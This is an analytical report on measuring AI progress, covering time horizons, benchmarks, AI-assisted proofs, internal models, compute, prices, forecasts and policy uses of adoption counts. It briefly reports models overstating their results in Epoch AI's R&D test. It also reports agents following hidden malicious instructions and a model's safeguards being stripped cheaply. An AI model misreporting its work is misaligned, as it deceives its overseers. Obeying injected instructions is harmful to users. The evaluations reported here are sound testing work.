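The gap is wider when the standard is 80 percent success. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap comes from the human times used to measure task length. An expert in the field may need only a tenth of the time METR records for a task, but even a full tenfold correction would leave the extrapolated estimates three or four times as long as Naam's.

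Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. Agents may be finishing more long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Or researchers may be handing over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

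Agents' success at OpenAI also depends heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded on 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, 35 percent of those involving launching them, and 25 percent of those involving writing code to run finished models. A single time horizon for "AI research" would average over these differences.

### Work that is hard to score

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. This is easiest when software can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. It is much harder for work such as choosing a research direction, where it may take months to tell whether the choice succeeded. Tests that rely on automatic scoring therefore tend to cover the kinds of work that training improves most.

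Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, so these results show lower ability but not a lack of progress.

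*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of six recent models on work that its own staff do. None of the models met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

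A model can average 82 percent and still fail every task under all-or-nothing scoring. For example, a report that contains most of what a manager wanted may be unusable if it misses the main finding. The all-or-nothing result is more useful for deciding whether a model could replace an employee, while the average is more useful for judging how much of the work it could take over.

Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, kept their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important results. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to let models grade such tests. The tasks all come from one research group, and another employer might rank the models differently.

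Epoch AI tested more ambitious work in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), which asked models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups.

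Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the problem. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent such a method. A test of invention can quickly become outdated because the answer may be in the next models' training data. The test also covered only one invention, so a single good or bad idea could account for much of the difference between 15 and 2 percent.

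### Solved problems as evidence

Unsolved research problems avoid this difficulty because no training data can contain the answer. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

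A proof that VP ≠ VNP appeared in the same month, resolving a question in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. The question concerns the permanent of a matrix, which resembles the determinant but has no minus signs. A computer can find the determinant of even a large matrix with a modest number of additions and multiplications, and the proof shows that this is impossible for the permanent. It does not settle the more famous question of whether P equals NP.

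A benchmark score averages over many tasks, but a single proof that settles an unsolved problem is enough to show that AI can do mathematics at least that difficult. Unsolved problems also don't saturate the way benchmarks do. Developers would find it hard to exaggerate a result that anyone with the right software can check.

A proof is much less informative about how often AI succeeds. Companies choose which problems to attempt and have little reason to announce failed attempts. One solved problem out of ten attempts would look the same in the news as one out of a thousand, although the first system would be far more reliable. According to *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which is some evidence that the result was not a lucky accident.

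Human help is also hard to measure. Alpöge worked on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the final proof does not show how they divided the work. A benchmark run under fixed conditions compares models more clearly because each gets the same tools and instructions.

Famous problems are also too few to measure a rate of progress. Two major proofs in one month and none in the next would not mean that AI had stopped improving. They differ too much in difficulty to be counted like tasks in a test, and nobody knew in advance how hard each problem would be for AI.

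The largest limitation is that these proofs come from fields where answers can be checked. Epoch AI cautions that work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much as other work since reasoning models arrived in 2024. Consistent with that caution, AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but METR's staff found no use that month for any evaluation that AI had designed. The proof is therefore strong evidence of AI's ability in mathematics but only weak evidence of its ability in research that depends on judgment.

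### Unreleased models

Some of the autumn's results came from models that the public cannot use. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* presented a faster method for a logic problem that many researchers had assumed to require exponential time. An internal Claude model found the core of the method without human input. In December, Anthropic posted a result that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, an internal model found that argument too. No index of public models included this evidence about the capability frontier when the results appeared.

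Internal models may be much more capable than public ones. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release the strongest of these safely. The report relies on people inside the companies, so it includes no score that outsiders could compare with those of the best public models.

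METR has seen more direct evidence. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and examined test scores for the company's models, including three internal models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes these three as better than any the public has seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main result, which is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

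This acceleration is harder to see without the internal models. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the pace of progress otherwise unchanged. When the internal models are included, the faster growth continues after the jump. Two analysts could therefore disagree about whether progress is speeding up only because one of them has seen more models.

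METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research rather than to faster growth in training compute. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, far more than the measured speed-up of 1.9 times. Similarly, coding activity has grown far more than software releases.

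Outsiders cannot easily settle the disagreement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that METR depends on the company's cooperation for its access. METR could disclose that redactions were made, so readers can at least see where they have to rely on its judgment.

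OpenAI has also revealed something about its internal models by sharing their log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower perplexity. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further one to OpenAI's next internal model.

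Perplexity covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar perplexity, although later stages of training made GPT-5.2 far more capable. Figures from different companies are also hard to compare, because companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Still, OpenAI's record includes a model that has not been tested on any public benchmark.

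The gap in public evidence could grow. Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, public indices and time horizons could level off while the most capable models kept improving, and outsiders would have to rely on what the companies disclosed or allowed evaluators to publish.

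## Computing power, prices and expert forecasts

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps private, but they can estimate how much computing power developers use for training, track what companies charge, and ask experts what they expect. Computing power can give early warning of an advance because companies build data centres before they train models. Prices for a given ability start to fall only after some model has that ability, and forecasters have often raised their estimates only after models improved.

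### How Epoch AI estimates training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers often do not publish it, but Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, explains how to work it out from other details.

One method uses the hardware. OpenAI reported that it trained iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, for roughly 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which performs at most 125 trillion operations per second. Real training runs fall well short of the maximum, partly because chips have to wait for data, so Epoch AI assumes 30 percent of it:

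2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 125 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

Epoch AI prefers a second method when it knows the model's size and the amount of training data. A language model performs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore about six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains once on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation includes only those parameters.

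If a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate the model's compute by comparing its benchmark scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Such estimates are not evidence that compute predicts scores, because they are based on that assumption, and Epoch AI advises researchers to leave these models out of studies of that relationship.

Epoch AI grades each compute estimate by how far off it could be. The 90 percent range extends by a factor of 3 in either direction for the best estimates, 10 for the middle grade and 31 for speculative ones, such as GPT-4's. A factor of 31 equals about two years of growth in compute at the current rate, so a speculative estimate cannot show which of two models released a few months apart used more compute.

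### Growth since 2020 and the largest known run

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year. Better chips account for much of the difference, as computing performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023.

In a 2026 summary, Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That record may be out of date, because the summary also puts the largest data centre at the capacity of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while the November figures give 1.5 million for SpaceX's Colossus 2. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and fivefold growth a year would have brought the record to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either the largest runs have grown more slowly than the trend, or developers have not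 disclosed them.

There were practical reasons for a slowdown in 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of that year. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have used about half of them for three months, and the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. He expected no run of that size in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, until 2027.

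### Why compute is a loose guide to scores

When a developer enlarges one model family without changing its methods, compute predicts benchmark scores fairly well. Epoch AI gives GPT-4's coding performance as an example. Across developers with different data and methods, scores still rise with compute but are harder to predict.

Some models from 2025 show how loosely compute and capability can be related. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, making it the first new GPT model to use less than its predecessor. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model, yet Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. A ranking by compute would have put GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, and Grok 4 far above both GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

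Developers run many small experiments to find training methods that produce better models with the same number of operations. An estimate for the final training run leaves out the computing power used in these experiments, although they may have improved the model more than a larger final run would have.

Reasoning at run time weakens the link further. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and it can often score higher by extending that chain, with no extra training compute. Developers also found that extra training in reasoning could match the gains from a much larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. The frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Growth in training compute is unlikely to explain this difference,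 because Epoch AI fits the same fivefold rate to the whole period since 2020.

Measuring compute in data centres is more useful for forecasting than measuring it in finished models, because an estimate for a particular model usually comes after its release, when anyone can test the model directly. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and Epoch AI tracks construction through satellite images and permits. It expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100 chips by January 2028, about two and a half times that of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

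Even so, construction shows only how much computing power companies will have, not how they will use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025. Their computing power has grown faster than the world total because they have taken a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that once that share stops rising, their growth will depend on how fast the world produces chips, which could slow the growth in capability. Analysts could see signs of that slowdown in chip sales before it appeared in any benchmark.

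### The falling price of a given score

Prices are easier to observe than training runs because companies publish them. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks, which cover maths, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, over three years.

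Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 percent for about 30 cents a question. They call the model o3, but Epoch AI's index dates o3 to April, so it was probably the smaller o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. This 725-fold price drop equals at least 80-fold a year, which is far from typical.

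How fast costs fall depends on the ability and on how new it is. Costs fell 16- to 19-fold a year for maths problems, but only 7- to 10-fold for game-based puzzles. They fell 75-fold a year just after a model first reached a score, and 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than better technology. Costs can also fall without any change to the model, as when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent in July 2026 and made every score it could reach five times cheaper.

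A broader measure of prices gives a much slower fall than 13-fold a year, which is a 92 percent annual drop. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. For a fixed level of ability, Zhu estimated that prices fell about 40 percent a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 59 percent. Holding ability fixed matters because a company might charge $10 per million tokens for one model and later the same for a better one, so that $10 buys more ability even though the list price hasn't changed.

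The two results differ mainly because Roodman and Bye follow only the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu covers the whole range of models on sale, including expensive ones. A customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model would see a fall closer to the 13-fold estimate. Zhu also measures the price per token, which misses savings from models that need fewer tokens to answer a question. Zhu tried to measure the price per completed task as well, but could not establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against the 13-fold estimate because the per-task data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of the cheapest.

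Both estimates rely on benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. Zhu removed six suspect benchmarks and found that the models' order hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But removing them also cut the estimated rate of price decline by at least half under one statistical method. A capability scale can therefore rank models reliably but give misleading distances between them. This also matters for claims about how many points the frontier gains in a year.

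### Cheaper access and a higher frontier

A fall in the price of a fixed score shows that an existing ability is spreading to more users, not that AI can do anything new. By the time Luna could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond for almost nothing, GPT-5.5 had already scored 96 percent in CAISI's tests. Small open-weight models show the same spread. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* puts the best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

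Frontier developers, however, spend about 3.5 times more on training each year than the year before, and users may also pay more when they give models longer and harder tasks. To test whether progress on long tasks depends on such spending, Redwood Research limited what the AI could cost relative to a person. Time horizons doubled about every three months even under the strictest limit. This result may be too favourable, because models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, but it suggests that higher spending is not the main reason for the advance.

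Prices follow changes in capability, since nobody can measure the price of achieving a benchmark score until a model has achieved it. Lower prices per token may also contribute to the next advance, because they let a developer have a model reason for longer, or run many copies at once, within the same budget.

### What the expert panel expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in the first three surveys, experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their forecasts.

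The survey of April and May 2026 asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

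The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80 percent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts' range was wide, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

News reports can easily omit the condition that the event happens at all. An 80 percent chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50 percent chance that it happens by 2050 if it ever does, gives only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. By the same reasoning, the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

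The question's wording also matters because it asks when panelists will agree that AGI exists, not when it will exist. A forecaster who expects the other panelists to be slow to accept that AGI exists should give a later date. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after a reader found an error involving this kind of question, according to the discussion under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

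### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on benchmarks. In an earlier project, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how well the best models would do by June 2025 on three tests: MATH (competition maths), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (reading long texts). Models reached scores to which experts had assigned probabilities of only 21.4, 25 and 43.5 percent, respectively, and superforecasters underestimated progress even more. One general advance can raise scores on every test, so the three outcomes were not independent, and the experts' forecasts are closer to one large error than to three. Multiplying their probabilities, which gives about 2 percent, would therefore understate the chance of all three results.

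In a separate study of biological risks, most experts expected AI to reach a critical threshold no earlier than 2030, but it had already done so in early 2025.

The 2026 panel may have repeated the mistake. It forecast the length of the longest software task that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos, which was already most of the increase that panelists expected by the end of the year.

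The median forecast for eight-hour tasks was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. METR found in November that time horizons at 50 percent success were doubling every 3.6 months. If horizons at 80 percent success had grown at that rate since May, they would have passed eight hours around October 2026. They may have grown more slowly, as Naam found on OpenAI's own research tasks.

Forecasts also tend to change after events. When the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered a question twice, nine months apart, both groups came to expect AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040. New participants cannot explain the change. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) likewise follows individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. A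 revised forecast therefore often reflects a change that benchmarks have already recorded.

This record is a reason to expect short-term benchmark forecasts to be too low, but it is weaker evidence about the 2050 date. A model can score highly on a maths test without being able to do an accountant's or a lawyer's whole job, and the panel's definition requires success in every such occupation at a limited cost. Nobody has yet been able to check such a forecast against an outcome.

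## How governments have used adoption counts

Government bodies have used downloads, derivative models and usage figures to judge both how good a country's AI is and how many people depend on it. The second use is easier to defend, because a large number of users is weak evidence that a model is capable but helps to estimate how many people a flaw in the model could affect.

### US monitoring and CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation

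In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. It advised against restrictions for the time being and proposed that officials instead monitor the risks by collecting evidence, comparing it with thresholds, and acting if the risks grew. The agency focused mainly on how much risk open weights add beyond the risk from closed models and existing technology. It also proposed tracking the gap between the best closed and open models, since a dangerous ability would probably appear in a closed model first, giving officials time to prepare.

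The agency wrote the report under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but CAISI has since done part of this monitoring under Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI's tasks include assessing the capabilities of foreign AI systems and, as a separate item, their adoption.

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 percent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. Meanwhile, downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January.

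These findings are compatible because the download figure measures the change in DeepSeek's downloads since the month when R1 made the company famous, while the benchmarks compare its models with American ones, three of which are closed and have no downloads.

CAISI also inferred that R1's release drove adoption of Chinese models across the AI ecosystem. DeepSeek's downloads support this for DeepSeek but not for other Chinese companies. Qwen's share of new derivatives probably began its lasting rise after September 2024, several months before R1 came out.

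CAISI's full report included more adoption figures, which support different conclusions. According to CryptoRank, American companies still had the most downloads across all models, with OpenAI in first place. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models were ahead by then, but they counted only language models, and much of OpenAI's total probably came from older models of other kinds, such as CLIP.

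CryptoRank also reports that developers had shared more models built on Qwen than on the models of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI combined. But in the Hub's undated table of developers, which covers derivatives of all kinds, Qwen has about 7 percent fewer than Google, OpenAI and Meta's two accounts combined, even without Microsoft. The counts may differ because CAISI included only recent derivatives or only language models.

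CAISI used OpenRouter data to measure use through an API. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports 97.5 million queries for V3.1 in the four weeks after its release, about 25 percent more than the American open-weight model in the comparison had in its first month. This is good evidence that V3.1 was popular among open-weight models on OpenRouter, but users of ChatGPT, the leading closed service, sent roughly 740 times as many messages over four weeks that summer. DeepSeek's total use was certainly higher than the OpenRouter figure, which leaves out its own app and API.

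CAISI has kept its conclusions about capability separate from these counts. For its May 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, it relied on tests alone and published no adoption figures.

### The Commission's inference from Qwen's derivatives

In March 2026, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a staff paper on China's open approach to AI. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) argues that this approach creates a feedback loop. Chinese developers release their weights and charge little, so many people adopt and modify the models. Other developers build on those modifications, and the improved models attract more users. In a second loop, factories and robots that run the models produce data for training the next ones. The News quotes the Commission as calling the result a "self-reinforcing competitive advantage".

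The main count behind the first loop is Qwen's total of more than 100,000 derivatives at the end of 2025. Luong adds that seven of the top ten models in a download ranking for 8 November to 8 December were Chinese, and that developers uploaded derivatives of Chinese models at nearly twice the rate for American ones.

These figures support the claim that wide adoption leads to many modifications, but they do not show that the modifications make later Chinese models better. The paper counts every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version uploaded to the Hub. A quantized copy gives Alibaba nothing new to learn from, and an adapter for one company's customer service probably gives it very little. According to a footnote in the paper, national totals can be greatly inflated when trackers count derivatives as separate models.

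Luong's examples are more informative than the total. DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on the output of R1, and claims that the new model outperforms OpenAI's o1-mini. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, fine-tuned another Qwen model to caption videos, and that version topped the download ranking. Both cases show that reuse can produce a useful model without the cost of training one from scratch, but not that it advances the frontier. A few automated jobs processing large numbers of videos could also account for many of the captioning model's downloads.

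DeepSeek built the full R1 on its own V3, which makes R1 a weaker example than if it had been built on another company's model. *Two Loops* lists R1 as based on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, but only the smaller versions that DeepSeek released alongside it were based on those models.

Luong writes that the top American models keep a narrow lead despite the adoption of Chinese models. Luong also argues that China could still gain an advantage in manufacturing and robotics, because small specialised models may matter more there than frontier models do.

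### The House report on American companies

In November 2026 the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China treated adoption itself as a security risk. Their report compares Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

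In the House report, the broadest measure of adoption is that Chinese models account for 41 percent of downloads from the leading open-model platform, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). That matches Hugging Face's worldwide figure from the spring, so it does not show how much American companies use Chinese models.

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60 percent of the token requests OpenRouter received from the United States in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because companies can run them on their own servers. But OpenRouter's data also leave out closed models that companies buy directly from the developers, so the open-weight share of all American use could be higher or lower than 60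 percent.

The committees' best evidence comes from three companies that answered their questions. Bot Mutiny gives these details:

- Airbnb runs modified Qwen models on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 interactions with guests and hosts a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 Chinese model families in ways it considers non-trivial, which means at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs.
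- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model.

These records show real use but not how typical the companies are, and the committees call them illustrative. The records also weaken the comparison with Huawei. DoorDash said replacing one model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch most other uses to a different model almost immediately.

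Adoption creates a security risk only if the models have flaws that matter in these uses. The committees rely on separate evidence for those flaws, such as research finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions a politically sensitive topic. They also warn that ordinary evaluations may miss flaws. Uren calls this part of the argument "a bit handwavy", because any AI system could have flaws that are hard to detect. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' output as untrusted, verifies the model files and uses several overlapping safeguards.

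The report says an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny adds that removing most of the model's safeguards cost an estimated $4,400 and cut its refusal rate for harmful requests from about 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

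This danger would exist even if no American company used the model, because an attacker needs only one copy. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes 12 recommendations, including one to bar Chinese models from federal contract work. That measure addresses dependence and hidden flaws but would not reduce this danger. The committees also propose an AI bill of materials, a list of the models and other components inside a product. If companies kept such lists, officials could count the products that contain a model instead of guessing from downloads.

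### Users and market reach in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes a model's reach an explicit factor in regulation. The Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing the models and reporting serious incidents. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also place a model in this class if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on the criteria in Annex XIII.

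Five of the seven criteria concern the model itself: its parameter count, training data, training compute, input and output types, and results on benchmarks and other evaluations. The other two concern reach. They are the number of registered end-users and whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the EU's internal market. The Act presumes such an impact once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to the model. Reaching that number does not automatically put a model in the class, because the Commission has to consider the other criteria too.

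Counting registered users works best for closed models, whose customers need accounts. A company that downloads a Qwen model and runs it on its own servers doesn't have to register with Alibaba, even if it uses the model to answer thousands of customers a day. The count of registered users in Annex XIII may therefore leave out many of the people who use open-weight models.

The compute threshold is also unlikely to cover the most popular of these models. Luong lists Alibaba's largest model, Qwen3-Max, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the threshold. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same 36 trillion tokens would need about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a sixth of the threshold, however many people used it.

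The Commission can update Annex XIII and could add downloads or derivatives to it, but automated downloads and spam could then help push a model over a legal limit. The Act defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer could also contest the designation of a popular but weak model.

### How many people a flaw would affect

The harm from a flaw depends on how often it causes a failure, how serious each failure is, and how many people use the model. Tests can help measure the first two, and the failure rates don't depend on the number of users. CAISI found that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work. When CAISI used a common technique for getting around safeguards, the DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests,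 compared with 8 percent for the American models.

The more a model is used, the more failures a given failure rate produces. If a flaw affected one in 10,000 interactions, Airbnb's assistant would fail about eight times a day. A model with the same flaw that handled a hundred interactions a day would fail about once every three months.

A model can be widely used without being very capable, or the reverse. The text-embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is far from the capability frontier, but a flaw in it could disrupt searches in a great many products. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, which was near the frontier at the time, from general release, so few people could have encountered a flaw in it.

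Derivative counts are also more useful for this purpose, because a fine-tune or quantized copy can inherit a flaw from its base model. Indirect derivatives should count too. An official who wanted to warn everyone affected by a flaw in IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, would need a list of all its direct and indirect derivatives. Many of those may have no users, and further training may have removed the flaw from some, so the list would show where to look for affected users but not how many there are.

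Political debate often conflates adoption with capability. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that people in Washington group the use of open-weight models with talent, data and electricity and conclude that China is winning the AI race, even though evaluations keep placing Chinese models months behind. Qian considers many of these factors unimportant for progress at the frontier.

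### Whether reuse speeds later progress

Luong's feedback loop is a reason to think adoption matters for future capability, even if it is poor evidence of present capability. When many people use a developer's models, the developer can learn from users' modifications, earn money for research, and collect data on how the models fail.

The House investigation suggests that adoption has so far brought Chinese developers little money or data. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. A company that runs a model on its own servers need not send the developer any data. Developers may start to receive payments, since the two House committees report that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

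Modifications can help the original developer when others publish them, but they also help its competitors. Anysphere used Moonshot AI's work to build an American product and kept the result proprietary.

If reuse greatly sped up Chinese progress, the American lead should have shrunk as adoption grew. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI found that the leading American models tended to stay about eight months ahead, even though Chinese downloads and derivatives had grown quickly over the previous year. Its later estimates of the gap are smaller, but they come from different tests. Even a real narrowing could have other causes. The committees, for example, attribute much of China's apparent progress to developers who trained their models on output harvested from American ones.

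The benefits of reuse may also take longer to appear, or may appear outside frontier models. Luong expects them mainly in small models for factories, logistics and robots, and CAISI's benchmarks do not test that kind of work.
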